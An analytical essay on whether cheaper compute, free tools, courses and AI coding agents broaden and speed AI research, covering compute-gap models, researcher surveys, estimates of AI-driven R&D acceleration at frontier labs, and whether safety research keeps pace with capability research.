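*$100K or 100 Days* (2024) surveyed 50 academics at 35 institutions about the computing hardware available to them. A typical respondent had four graphics chips for days at a time, and 85% had no money to rent more. Four A100s, the fastest of the popular chips in the survey, have only slightly more computing power than one H100. Seven of the innovations in Barnett's catalogue used no more hardware than that, including the Transformer, AdamW and RMSNorm. The most recent of the seven dates from December 2021.

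Many academics have responded by studying models that companies release. After Google released its language model BERT in 2018, the number of NeurIPS papers about BERT and related models more than tripled between 2019 and 2021. Some of the divide also reflects choice, because companies value small improvements to well-studied methods more than academics do. *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact* (2026) presents evidence for its title from conference papers on language processing, although earlier work found a link between graphics chips and citations. Citations are a poor guide to frontier progress, since a widely cited paper may never influence a leading model.

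### Two predictions about falling costs

Cheaper training could narrow the gap between small and large builders or leave it in place. In *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023), Pilz, Heim and Brown expect both groups to advance. Heim and Pilz's summary of that paper, *What Increasing Compute Efficiency Means for the Proliferation of Dangerous Capabilities*, gives the example of an image classifier with 93% accuracy, which cost over $1,000 to train in 2017 and $5 in 2021.

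When training becomes more efficient, the price of a given ability falls, and more people can build what only a few could build before. This is called the access effect. The same money also buys a better model, which is called the performance effect. If training becomes three times more efficient, someone with $1,000 can build what used to cost $3,000, and a company with $100 million can build what used to cost $300 million. The company still reaches new abilities first, and everyone else follows after a delay.

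In this simple model, budgets stay the same and everyone gets the same improvements. In reality, the largest investors have increased their spending faster than others and keep some methods secret, which widens the gap. The gap narrows again when companies release a model's weights, or when an ability nears the point where further progress hardly matters.

*Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson, 2025) predicts that the gap will eventually close even if the leaders keep increasing their spending. It compares a "meek" developer who always spends $1,000 on training with a leader who starts at $1,000 and multiplies that spending by 3.57 each year. Better chips multiply both developers' effective compute by 1.4 a year, and better methods multiply it by another 2.8. The meek developer's effective compute therefore grows 3.9-fold a year and the leader's 14-fold.

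The leader pulls ahead at first, but each further reduction in loss takes a larger multiple of compute. With an exponent of 0.155, the gap in loss is widest after 3.3 years and then shrinks. With an older estimate of the exponent, 0.057, the gap is widest after about ten years.

The prediction depends on small and large builders gaining equally from new methods, which the LSTM results call into question. The last column of the table uses the same formula with rates implied by *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. These are about 2.1 a year for the leader and about 1.3 a year for the meek developer, the latter based on the 20-fold gain at 10^16 operations. A budget of $1,000 buys more than 10^16 operations, so the true gap would probably lie between the two columns.

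| Years | Leader's spending compared with the meek developer's | Gap in loss, equal gains from methods | Gap in loss, smaller gains for small models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 45 times | 0.20 | 0.36 |
| 10 | 340,000 times | 0.09 | 0.31 |
| 20 | 110 billion times | 0.01 | 0.13 |

The gap still closes in the last column, but after ten years it is about three and a half times as wide as in the original version. The 20-year row is only an illustration, because by then the leader would be spending more than $100 trillion a year, about as much as the world economy produces.

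### What would tell the predictions apart

Whether the gap closes depends on the measure of ability. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026), a sequel to the meek-models paper by an overlapping team, proves that the gap always closes on a measure with an upper limit, such as a test score. On a measure without a limit, the gap closes only if performance grows extremely slowly, more slowly than the logarithm of the logarithm of compute.

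A cheap AI model will eventually succeed at one-hour tasks about as often as an expensive one, because success rates can't go above 100%. But there is no upper limit on the length of task a model can handle, so the expensive model can keep its lead on that measure indefinitely. Similarly, a cheap phone can now beat the world chess champion, but a stronger chess program can still beat the phone.

Both predictions could therefore be right for different uses of AI. Researchers could test this directly by training a model on the same budget every year, using the best public methods, and comparing it with frontier models on both kinds of measure. If the meek-models argument holds for the abilities people care about, the gap on those abilities should eventually shrink. A gap that widens for a few years wouldn't settle the question, because the argument also implies that the gap widens at first.

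Evidence is mixed on whether cheaper or smaller models are catching up with the best ones. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson found that models in a fixed price range for users were catching up on a harder version of the MMLU exam. When they compared models with a fixed number of weights, the gap seemed constant or growing. The price comparison is less relevant to small builders, since a company may have spent a great deal to train a model that is cheap to use.

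*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) analysed 809 models released between late 2022 and early 2025. At the frontier, compute explained 80% to 90% of performance, and the best model's training compute grew about 5,000-fold. Better methods mattered more for small models. The compute needed for a modest score fell 50-fold among the main developers and about 8,000-fold with smaller developers included. These results fit the access effect well, but also suggest that small builders can't reach the frontier through better methods alone. The study leaves out reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and relies on outside estimates of compute for several closed models.

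Secrecy would slow any convergence, since small builders can use only the methods that become public. Fogelson and colleagues argue that, on measures with a maximum score, the gap would still close in the long run as long as some progress is shared. But a small model that scores nearly as well as a giant one could still be a poor place to test methods that help more at larger scales.

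## What AI researchers say limits their progress

Researchers can describe the experiments that nobody had the time or money to run, which catalogues of discoveries leave out. Most researchers stress the need for skilled people when they discuss what limits their own projects, but they give more credit to cheaper computing when they discuss progress across the whole field.

### A decade with half the researchers

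For its *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, the research group AI Impacts surveyed people who had recently published at the machine learning conferences NeurIPS or ICML. It asked how much progress there would have been if only half as many researchers had worked on AI over the past decade. The median answer, from 71 people, was 30% less. Other questions covered computing costs, training data, funding and algorithms, with 59 to 71 answers each. AI Impacts repeated these questions in its *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*.

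| Imagined change | Less progress, 2016 median | Less progress, 2022 median |
|---|---|---|
| Half as much researcher effort | 30% | 25% |
| Computing costs fall 5-fold instead of 20-fold | 50% | 60% |
| Half as much work on training data | 40% | 50% |
| Half the funding | 40% | 35% |
| Half as much progress in algorithms | 50% | 50% |

The answer about researchers implies a rough exponent. If progress is proportional to the number of researchers raised to a power x, the 2016 median gives:

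0.5^x = 0.7, so x = ln 0.7 / ln 0.5 ≈ 0.51

With that exponent, doubling the number of researchers would produce about 43% more progress. The 2022 median gives an exponent of 0.42 and a gain of 33%. Both gains are within the economic models' range of 12% to 74% for equally able newcomers.

These figures don't apply directly to newcomers, because the question was about researchers "of the same quality." Halving the workforce in this way would remove half of the most brilliant people in the field, and a free course may not add anyone like them. If newcomers are one tenth as productive as established researchers, doubling the headcount would multiply the rate of progress by 1.1^0.51, an increase of about 5%. The question was also about losing researchers, and gaining the same number might not have an equal and opposite effect.

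The answer about computing costs can be roughly compared with the one about researchers. If costs had fallen steadily but only 5-fold, computing would have been twice as expensive as it actually was halfway through the period and four times as expensive at the end. Respondents thought this would have reduced progress more than losing half the researchers. They also expected a smaller loss from halving the number of researchers than from halving algorithmic progress, which suggests they thought half the researchers would have found more than half of the new methods. That fits the idea that researchers duplicate some of each other's work, although each person answered only three of the five questions, so the answers being compared came partly from different people.

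*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports a third survey, conducted in 2023 with researchers from a wider set of conferences and journals. Respondents again rated computing costs as the most important input, and they rated researcher effort and algorithms as the least important. Grace and colleagues stress that all five inputs seemed to matter substantially, which counts against the common view that cheap computing is the dominant cause of progress. Individual answers varied widely, and so many people answered 0% or 100% that some had probably misunderstood the question.

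### Skilled people or more chips

In mid-2022, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University surveyed AI researchers in the United States. *Resource Democratization* (Gelles, Kinoshita and colleagues, 2024) reports answers from 533 of them, mostly at universities. When asked about their most significant recent project, 90% rated specialised knowledge, talent or skills as very or extremely important to its success, compared with 52% for large amounts of compute and 51% for unique data.

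Gelles and colleagues also asked what respondents would spend the money on first if a project's budget doubled. About half would hire researchers, programmers or engineers, and about a fifth would buy compute. Respondents had turned down or abandoned projects more often for lack of data or people than for lack of compute. Most respondents (76%) had at least sometimes revised a project because they didn't have enough compute, but 43% had never rejected one for that reason.

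The same people answered differently about the field as a whole. About 59% strongly agreed that compute had driven AI progress over the past decade, while 32% strongly agreed that the growing number of researchers had. Both sets of answers can be right, because a project may depend on one person with a rare skill even if the field has plenty of people. Hiring that person may also take them from another team, which does little to speed up the field. Cheaper chips help every team, but people may hardly notice the benefit in any one project.

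Wider access relieves a talent shortage only if it produces the scarce kind of talent. A course can teach someone to train a standard model in a few weeks, but the specialised knowledge that respondents valued may take years to acquire. One respondent wrote that "more diversity of researchers" would benefit the field more than additional researchers would. The Landsat results give some support to that view, since new users took up neglected topics.

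Researchers also choose projects that fit the compute they have, which can hide a shortage. One told Gelles and colleagues, "I'm intentionally choosing the projects where I'm not blocked by these things." Someone who gave up on large models years ago may therefore report having enough chips. *The Main Resource is the Human*, CSET's summary of the survey, notes that most academics did not see compute as a major reason to leave for industry. Academics and industry researchers reported similar hours of chip use on their most compute-intensive projects, though the academics may have had slower chips.

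People who already used a lot of compute worried most about getting enough in the future. Gelles and colleagues conclude that compute is the main constraint for only a small minority of researchers, particularly those who work on large general-purpose models. But those researchers are the most likely to advance the strongest AI systems. The survey is therefore good evidence that a shortage of skilled people holds back much ordinary AI research, but weaker evidence that the shortage holds back work on the strongest systems.

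### What researchers at the leading companies expect

Company researchers work closer to the frontier, but interviews with them mostly concern a future in which AI does the research. Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) reports interviews from March 2024 with five current or former employees of leading AI companies. The interviewers described a company that replaces each employee with 30 AI copies, each as skilled as the original but 30 times faster. This would multiply the company's research labour by 900, while compute for experiments and training would grow at its usual rate.

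The five researchers thought progress might become 2 to 20 times faster. One expected ten years of normal progress to take four or five years, and another expected 60 years of progress to take three. Most said the main obstacle would be waiting for experiments to run. One said their company already had a backlog of experiments waiting for compute.

A 2-fold to 20-fold gain from 900 times the labour implies an exponent between about 0.10 and 0.44. The exponent of 0.51 from the 2016 survey would have implied a 33-fold gain. The difference may come more from the size of the imagined change than from disagreement, because a shortage of compute would limit the gain from a 900-fold increase in labour much more than the gain from a doubling.

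The interviews also suggest that small experiments and fine-tuning would gain most from extra people. A small experiment mostly requires someone's time to code it, so more labour would allow many more of them. One researcher said that fine-tuning was limited more by talent than by compute. Entrants can afford both kinds of work.

The five researchers disagreed about how far small experiments could replace large ones. One thought that running experiments at smaller scales wherever possible would speed up the experimental part of a project by 5%, while another thought it would make that part ten times faster. One researcher said some methods may need a large model, such as reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. It works on GPT-3 and GPT-4 but might not have improved GPT-2.

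Five people found through the interviewers' professional contacts can't represent the whole industry, and Forethought thinks they probably best represent researchers who expect fast progress. In August and September 2025, Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 people for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026). Eleven of them worked or had worked at frontier companies. Here too, compute came up as a possible limit on automated research in 11 interviews, and data in five.

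Human time was also a constraint. One company researcher called it "a very key constraint on progress", but expected the constraint to disappear once AI systems could evaluate their own work well enough to improve without help.

Fifteen participants distinguished between coming up with research ideas and carrying them out, and often thought that coming up with ideas would be harder for AI. Two of them said that producing ideas was easy and the hard part was telling good ones from bad. A PhD student added that most research ideas are mediocre and a few are extremely valuable, and that even experts with decades of experience struggle to recognise the valuable ones. If so, newcomers' suggestions will help most where a quick test can identify the good ones, as in the NanoGPT speedrun. At the frontier, where a decisive test is expensive, the few people with good judgement would have limited time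 to assess those suggestions.

### Whether the answers have changed

Compute seems to have become more prominent in researchers' answers since 2016, but the evidence for a real change is weak. Of these surveys, only those by AI Impacts repeated the same question with new samples of researchers over several years. Between 2016 and 2022, the median estimate of how much progress would be lost if computing cost more rose by ten percentage points, while the estimate for halving the number of researchers fell by five. Samples this small could produce a five-point difference by chance.

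Researchers in 2022 did not expect compute to keep growing in importance. In the CSET survey, 40% strongly agreed that compute would drive the next decade of progress, compared with 59% for the past decade. For better algorithms, the share rose from 31% to 53%. The share for more researchers hardly changed, from 32% to 35%, so respondents apparently didn't think better algorithms would require a much larger workforce.

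Researchers in the later interviews named compute more often, partly because the interviewers asked about a scenario with almost unlimited AI labour, where something other than labour has to be the limit. Their answers don't show that human researchers had stopped being scarce in 2024 or 2025.

More recent reports from the companies do describe a shortage of chips. In April 2026, Albergotti wrote in *The compute bottleneck could be good for tech innovation* that several frontier laboratories feared they had not spent enough on compute. Some had failed to secure enough chips, electricity or data centres, and others had underestimated customer demand. Chips used to serve customers aren't available for experiments, a trade-off that came up in ten of the interviews by Field and colleagues. Growing public use of AI could therefore slow research in the short run, even if the revenue later pays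 for more chips.

Cunningham and colleagues suggest asking company staff to compare the value of having twice as many people with that of having twice as much compute. None of these surveys included that question, and the answers would be much more useful here than another list of obstacles.

### How far to trust the answers

People can be wrong about what speeds up even their own work. In an early 2025 study, METR found that software developers overestimated AI's effect on how long their tasks took by an average of 40 percentage points. It is much harder to judge how an entire field would progress over a hypothetical decade.

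Survey answers also depend on how the questions are worded. METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers how much AI tools had increased the value of their work, and the median answer ranged from 1.4 to 2 times depending on the question. METR had designed two of the questions to get roughly the same answer, but they didn't. When METR asked about speed instead of value, the median was 3 times, perhaps because people use AI for quick tasks they wouldn't otherwise have bothered with. Survey results are therefore hard to interpret without the exact wording. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* raises this problem about Anthropic's survey of its own staff.

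Researchers may also have reasons to favour one answer. According to the law firm Gilbert + Tobin, CSET warned that self-interest and self-importance might have influenced its respondents. This is a reasonable worry about the 90% who stressed talent. Such bias can't explain the AI Impacts results, in which researchers ranked the number of researchers near the bottom, so those results are more believable. Hope may also influence answers. One of Forethought's interviewees found the idea of runaway progress through software alone terrifying, and so was glad that others expected a compute bottleneck.

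People who answer these surveys may differ from those who don't. About 17% of the researchers AI Impacts contacted in 2022 replied, as did only about 2% of those METR emailed in 2026. According to AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), authors with more than 1,000 citations were about two thirds as likely to take part as the average person contacted. Nearly everyone in these surveys also already works in the field, which is a more basic problem for the question of access. The surveys can't measure what people kept out by the cost or the mathematics would have discovered.

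### How free tools changed the direction of research

Researchers are probably more reliable when they describe how their own working methods have changed. Max Langenkamp and Daniel Yue interviewed 23 practitioners for a 2022 study of free machine learning software. In a summary, Langenkamp and Hadfield-Menell describe three effects: standardisation, easier experimentation and the growth of communities.

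Researchers standardised on a few frameworks. Several had large shares of users in 2016, but by June 2022 PyTorch alone accounted for 62% of the public code released with research papers. Experiments became easier partly because PyTorch runs a model line by line, like an ordinary program, whereas early versions of TensorFlow required researchers to define the whole calculation in advance. Langenkamp and Hadfield-Menell argue that this let people think of new designs as well as build old ones faster. Their example is the Tree-LSTM, a network that follows the branching structure of a sentence.

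The communities that grew up around these tools answered beginners' questions and reported bugs. Some users became major contributors, and the company behind the software then hired them. This is direct but anecdotal evidence that free tools can lead outsiders into professional AI work.

Langenkamp and Hadfield-Menell also argue that good tools drew researchers towards deep learning and away from other approaches. They compare PyTorch with FastDownward, the most popular free tool for automated planning, in which a program works out a series of actions to reach a goal. FastDownward was awkward to install, and a web search for an error message often found nothing, whereas a PyTorch user could usually solve a problem with one search. Jobs were another attraction, as one recruitment site had over 15,000 adverts that mentioned deep learning, compared with eight for automated planning.

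On this account, deep learning's better tools attract more researchers and employers, who then improve the tools further. Langenkamp and Hadfield-Menell concede that deep learning also has technical advantages, and that it is hard to tell how much of its success comes from these and how much from the tools. Its results since 2022 strengthen the technical explanation, but nobody knows how well the alternatives would have performed with the same engineering support.

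Wider access could therefore change the direction of AI research as well as its speed. Tools that concentrate people on deep learning speed up progress if deep learning is the best route to stronger AI. But if a neglected approach would eventually have worked better, the tools may have delayed that approach, even as the number of papers and trained researchers grew. The choice of approach can also affect safety. Langenkamp and Hadfield-Menell give the example of flight software, which engineers check with programs that can prove it has no bugs, a guarantee that deep learning could not offer.

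## What happens when AI agents supply the skills

Anyone who can pay to run a coding agent can use it to build models without learning how. This lowers the barrier for beginners further than courses and frameworks did. It also lets companies with a lot of computing power add research labour without hiring.

### What an agent can do for a beginner

Karpathy's nanochat, the $100 chatbot, is a good example because all of its code is public. A person with no training could ask an agent to rent the machine, install the software, fetch the text, start the training run and deal with any errors. The agent could then test the finished model and explain its score. The person would still have to pay for the chips, decide what the chatbot is for and notice if it does that job badly.

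Agents can also repeat other people's experiments. In a test called CORE-Bench, the AI model receives a published paper's code and data and has to rerun the experiments and get the same results. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, AI systems succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and had nearly mastered the test fifteen months later. METR estimated that Claude Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's models, had a time horizon of at least 16 hours, close to the longest that METR's tasks could measure.

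With an AI agent, a beginner can start from a working copy of a published experiment, but finding something new also takes judgement about which question to ask and when to distrust a result. Prime Intellect's agents sometimes rejected a new optimizer after testing it with unsuitable settings, and a beginner would probably not catch that mistake.

Anthropic analysed about 400,000 sessions of its own agent, Claude Code, from 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026, partly to learn whether people without formal coding experience can direct an agent through complex work. Over those seven months, the estimated value of a typical task rose by about 25%, based on what similar freelance jobs pay. People were evidently giving the agent more ambitious work. But they chose their own tasks, and freelance pay for similar jobs doesn't show whether the agent did the work well.

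A randomised trial would be better evidence. Researchers could ask a group of beginners to train a model, give half of them an agent, and compare the results. Nobody seems to have published such a trial yet.

### Trials of AI help for programmers

In the best-known trial of AI coding help, run in early 2025, METR asked 16 experienced developers to complete 246 tasks in free software projects they knew well. METR randomly chose whether they could use AI on each task, so that they couldn't save it for the tasks that suit it. *METR's Time Horizon Metric Reveals AI's Exponential Task Gains* reports that the developers took 19% longer when they could use AI, although they believed it had made them faster.

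This is a poor guide to what beginners gain. An expert who knows a project well can often make a change faster than they can explain it to an AI, but a beginner may not be able to make it at all.

The tools have also improved. OpenAI's agents completed 23% of two- to four-hour tasks without help in March 2026 and 46% in October, according to the Chinese business site Huxiu (虎嗅网, 2026). These figures are OpenAI's own and measure agents working alone, not people working with them.

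Companies more often report how much code their staff produce. The Decoder reports that in the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's engineers shipped eight times as much code a day as in 2024. But faster coding doesn't speed up the rest of a project. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that Anthropic's new bottleneck is the time people need to review the code. Anthropic calls this an example of Amdahl's law, which engineers use to calculate how much a faster part speeds up the whole:

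overall speedup = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Here p is the share of the work that gets faster and s is how many times faster it gets. If writing code takes half of a project's time, an agent that makes coding eight times faster would make the whole project about 1.8 times faster, and even instant coding would only double the project's speed.

Paper counts have a similar weakness. An agent can draft text and run standard comparisons, so a researcher can publish more papers without discovering more. The number of AI publications had also been rising for a decade before agents arrived, so the total alone can't show how many papers agents added. A more informative measure would be how often other researchers adopt the methods in AI-assisted papers, compared with those in other papers.

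### How much research AI does at Anthropic

Anthropic has tried to measure how much of its research AI does. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* presents this share as one of three figures that would help the public follow the pace of AI development. According to the Chinese news site ITHome (IT之家, 2026), Anthropic drew about 15,000 model-development tasks from its internal records for July 2026, including chat messages, and sorted them into 378 detailed types. Claude then investigated how staff carried out each type of task, and a separate copy of Claude rated AI's part in it on a scale from no involvement to full autonomy.

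By this measure, Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. Leading means doing most of a task from a general instruction while people supervise. Claude at least collaborated on more than 90% of the work but did none of it fully autonomously.

The rise is steep, but the figure is based on one company's model rating its own contribution. It also measures work rather than discoveries, so Claude could lead a quarter of the work and still contribute few of the ideas that make the next model better.

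METR looked for an effect on the models themselves. Its staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on test results, compute and staffing. They measured progress with Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into a single score. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that, since October 2025, scores had risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other analyses of the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 times, and the figure fell to 1.4 when METR included other companies' models.

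METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the current acceleration, according to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026). METR tentatively credits AI with about 80% of the acceleration. Outsiders can't check that judgement because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative (METR, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, 2026).

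If AI did cause most of the doubling, it must have added a lot of labour. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher who didn't work on the assessment, estimates the amount. A model's abilities depend on training compute as well as methods. Compute kept growing at its old rate, so methods had to improve more than twice as fast to double the overall pace. Cotra allows for a range of 2 to 3 times because the size and cause of the speedup are uncertain.

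Better methods in turn take experiments as well as labour. If the two have equal weight in the Cobb-Douglas function, research labour has to rise by the square of that range, or 4 to 9 times. Ho and Whitfill's figures imply a labour exponent of one third for OpenAI, in which case labour would have to rise by the cube, or 8 to 27 times. Researchers also use up easy ideas sooner at the faster pace, so Cotra guesses that the labour gain today is about 10 times. Anthropic's staff informally estimate their own gain at about 12 times, although METR's trial showed how badly people can misjudge this.

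Cotra compares the gain to each researcher living through ten days for every day that passes in the outside world. Ten times as many people would not produce the same gain, because they would have to coordinate and would often try the same ideas. Cotra doubts that hiring any number of people could have sped up Anthropic's research this much. If Cotra is right, a much larger supply of course graduates couldn't have done it either.

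The doubling has a simpler explanation. The pseudonymous *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a collection of posts begun in 2024 on the forum LessWrong, points out that OpenAI's progress also roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models. Coding agents were too weak then to have caused it. Anthropic had no such jump at the time, so its later one may be the same gain from reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards successful answers, arriving about a year later. This fits the public scores quite well. METR saw evidence that isn't public, but it also thinks that causes other than AI contributed in late 2025.

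Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, argues that the speedup in the assessment counts against the most extreme view of compute limits, that extra labour barely helps unless compute also grows faster. The speedup doesn't test the more moderate view that compute will eventually limit progress to several times today's pace.

### Why OpenAI's loss fell faster in 2026

OpenAI released its record of its models' loss after pretraining in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) analyses the results for 13 models, all tested on the same sample of OpenAI's code. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since February 2026, roughly seven times as fast.

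GPT-4 had a loss of about 0.91, and OpenAI's models began to produce important new mathematics at about 0.76, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). A fall of that size would take almost seven years at the old rate and less than a year at the new rate. Pachocki thinks AI could conceivably bring an "avalanche" of advances in pretraining as soon as 2027.

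AI agents may already have contributed to the acceleration, since Huxiu reports that OpenAI's agent Codex helped with ideas about pretraining. In *gw's Shortform* (2026), the LessWrong user gw offers a less dramatic explanation than extra labour. On this account, OpenAI struggled to scale up pretraining for about two years, while its researchers kept finding improvements and the company kept acquiring chips. Once it solved its scaling problems, it could put those improvements and chips to use in a few months. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, described a model from around March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once.

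The earlier figures fit this account. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) points out that OpenAI's pretraining hardly improved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. Most of the company's progress in that period came from training after pretraining. The old trend therefore partly reflects a long pause, which makes the later fall look steeper. OpenAI also admits that its test sample is small, and some of the change may come from differences in how its models split up text.

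Better data could also have contributed. In the small-scale tests by Patel and Han, newer data improved efficiency about three times as much as newer model designs did. Separating these causes would require OpenAI to publish each model's compute and training data, and ideally to retrain an old design on new data and a new design on old data.

A lower loss doesn't translate directly into a more useful model either. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) explains that the measure leaves out reinforcement learning. The Swedish news site Techkoll (2026) reports that the ECI shows no break in trend like the one in OpenAI's loss. METR's researchers hypothesize that models may differ in how well they use long answers.

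### Compute as a source of researchers

Economists have begun to count AI systems as part of the research workforce. A simple version of the idea is:

N = K × C^γ

N is the amount of research labour that AI supplies, measured in human researchers. K is inference compute, the computing power used to run finished models. In the research production function, K stood for experimental compute instead. C is the models' capability, and γ (gamma) measures how strongly capability increases the labour from each unit of compute. If γ is 2, doubling the compute doubles the labour, and doubling the capability quadruples it.

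Human researchers need years of training, and a laboratory has to find and hire each one. In this formula, a laboratory can add skilled labour the same day by using its chips to run more copies of a model, although it then can't use those chips for experiments or customers.

AI labour also produces better models, which supply more labour. Cunningham and colleagues calculate that for progress to keep accelerating without more people or compute, each extra point on the ECI would have to raise the productivity of AI research by at least 15%. They roughly estimate that each point has raised it by 9% since coding agents appeared. Over ten points, gains of 9% per point multiply productivity by 2.4, while gains of 15% multiply it by 4. They think the gain per point has been rising, so it could reach 15% in the near future.

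The formula for N implies that enough copies of a weak model can replace a strong one, the same flaw Tadepalli found in simple counts of human researchers. The table instead uses Tadepalli's task model, with AI systems in place of newcomers. AI labour is measured in researcher-equivalents, the number of human researchers it would take to do the same work on the tasks AI can perform. Each result compares total research effort with the effort of people working without AI.

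| AI labour for each human researcher | AI can do half of the tasks | AI can do four fifths of the tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 10 researcher-equivalents | 4.3 times | 9.9 times |
| 1,000 researcher-equivalents | 5.8 times | 52 times |
| Unlimited | 5.9 times | 62 times |

A hundredfold increase in AI labour adds little if the model can do only half of the research tasks. A person with ten researcher-equivalents from a better model achieves more than someone with a thousand from the weaker one. But extra compute becomes far more valuable as the model improves, which favours whoever has both a strong model and a lot of compute.

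AI progress kept accelerating in 49% of Tadepalli's simulations, which held compute and the number of people fixed. The usual obstacle was the amount of AI labour each unit of compute provided, rather than the share of tasks AI could do. The model deliberately leaves out the compute needed for experiments and training, so the true limits could be tighter than the table suggests.

### Who gains more

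Beginners gain the most relative to what they could do before. Someone who could not write a program in 2024 can now have an agent adapt an open-weight model, and a radiologist with an unusual idea can test it without first spending a year learning to code. Wider access may help research mainly by bringing in people from other fields, and agents make it much easier for them to take part.

But agents may make newcomers' research less varied, because people who ask the same few models for ideas may try the same things. Most of the models in Prime Intellect's experiments produced similar ideas. Variety would then have to come from people who bring their own questions.

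The laboratories probably gain more at the frontier. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a comment by the forecaster Peter Wildeford, who estimates that companies use something like 10,000 times as much compute to run their own AI as members of the public do. This is a loose estimate, but if it is right, a company gets 10,000 times as much AI labour from the same model. With a γ of 2, an outsider would need a model 100 times as capable to make up the difference.

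Such a large advantage in labour would matter less if experiments were scarce. With a labour exponent of one third, 10,000 times the labour makes research only about 22 times faster. But the companies also have far more compute for experiments than the outsider does.

The companies' own agents are also better than the ones they rent out. The Taiwanese newspaper Liberty Times (自由時報, 2026) reported that OpenAI's published record includes an unreleased model with a loss of 0.732. At Anthropic, the acceleration became clear only when METR included internal models as well as public ones. Outsiders who rent the best available agent may therefore be using one that its maker has already replaced.

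Agents don't give outsiders the companies' unpublished methods either. Anthropic told METR that it withheld some information because the information could speed up other AI developers. An agent can help an outsider rediscover such a method, but some methods are valuable only at large scale. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an example with invented numbers, in which a mixture-of-experts design saves at most 10% of the compute in a run of 10^20 operations but makes a run of 10^25 operations four times as efficient. A beginner's agent could write the code for that design in an afternoon, but on a nanochat budget the beginner would see a gain of only a few percent and might move on.

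## Whether safety research keeps pace

If wider access speeds up both capability and safety research, its effect on risk depends largely on which speeds up more. Trying to advance protective technologies ahead of dangerous ones is called differential technological development, a term that Nielsen (2024), in *Notes on Differential Technological Development*, traces to a 2002 paper by the philosopher Nick Bostrom.

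### An illustrative model

Suppose, with invented numbers, that capability has to advance by 10 units before AI systems become dangerous, and that it advances by 1 unit a year. Safety researchers complete 0.5 units of work a year. The dangerous systems then arrive after 10 years, by which time researchers have finished 5 units of safety work. In general:

safety work finished in time = 10 × (safety units per year / capability units per year)

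| Change in speed | Years until dangerous systems | Safety work finished in time |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 5.0 units |
| Both double | 5 | 5.0 units |
| Capability 10% faster, safety 30% faster | 9.1 | 5.9 units |
| Capability 30% faster, safety 10% faster | 7.7 | 4.2 units |

The amount of safety research done before dangerous systems arrive depends only on how fast it progresses relative to capability research. A free course that makes capability research 10% faster can still do more good than harm if it makes safety research 30% faster, even though the dangerous systems arrive almost a year sooner.

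When both speeds double, the total stays at 5 units but everyone has five fewer years. People may want slower progress so that protective work comes before the dangerous technology, or so that efforts already under way have more years. *Slower tech development can be about ordering, gradualness, or distance from now* treats these as separate reasons.

The years matter because adding people can't speed up every kind of safety work. Suppose an international inspection agency takes nine and a half years to negotiate, staff and test. If governments start now, the agency is ready just in time at the original speeds but too late in every other row of the table, including the one where total safety work rises to 5.9 units.

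### Work that extra people cannot hasten

The safety researcher Nate Soares thinks that much of the most important work is like this. Soares's *A note about differential technological development* gives a simplified example in which making AGI safe takes 1,000 person-years of research. People can split 900 of these into five-year pieces and work on them at the same time. The other 100 consist of four pieces that each take 25 years, however many people help.

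If AGI is 26 years away, there is time to finish all the work. But if some research completes all 900 person-years of the divisible work and also brings AGI two years closer, there is no longer time to finish any of the four long pieces. Soares therefore rejects the common argument that work advancing both fields is justified because it helps safety more than capability.

Soares expects theory to take the longest, because it may require a new generation of researchers who grow up with a half-finished theory and see the problem afresh. *How to parallelize inherently serial theory work*, a follow-up discussion, repeats two of Soares's examples from other fields, Einstein's general relativity and Alexander Grothendieck's simplification of algebraic geometry. The work of observing how existing models behave is much easier to divide among many people. Most current safety research falls between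 theory and this kind of observation.

One objection readers raised to the post was that Soares's examples nearly all come from mathematics and theory, whereas engineers can divide up their work, as rapid technical progress during wars suggests. The reply was that nobody yet knows what a solution would involve even in principle, so engineers have no well-defined problem to divide up.

Another reader doubted that a complete theory is necessary. If AI improves gradually, people could use each generation of systems to help make the next one safe, and their methods would only have to stay slightly ahead. Developers would also have to hold back any system they don't yet know how to control.

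Safety researchers may also need capable models to study. For example, people can understand much of what a larger image network learns from varied photographs, but little of what a very small one learns from handwritten digits. If so, slower capability research would delay some safety research.

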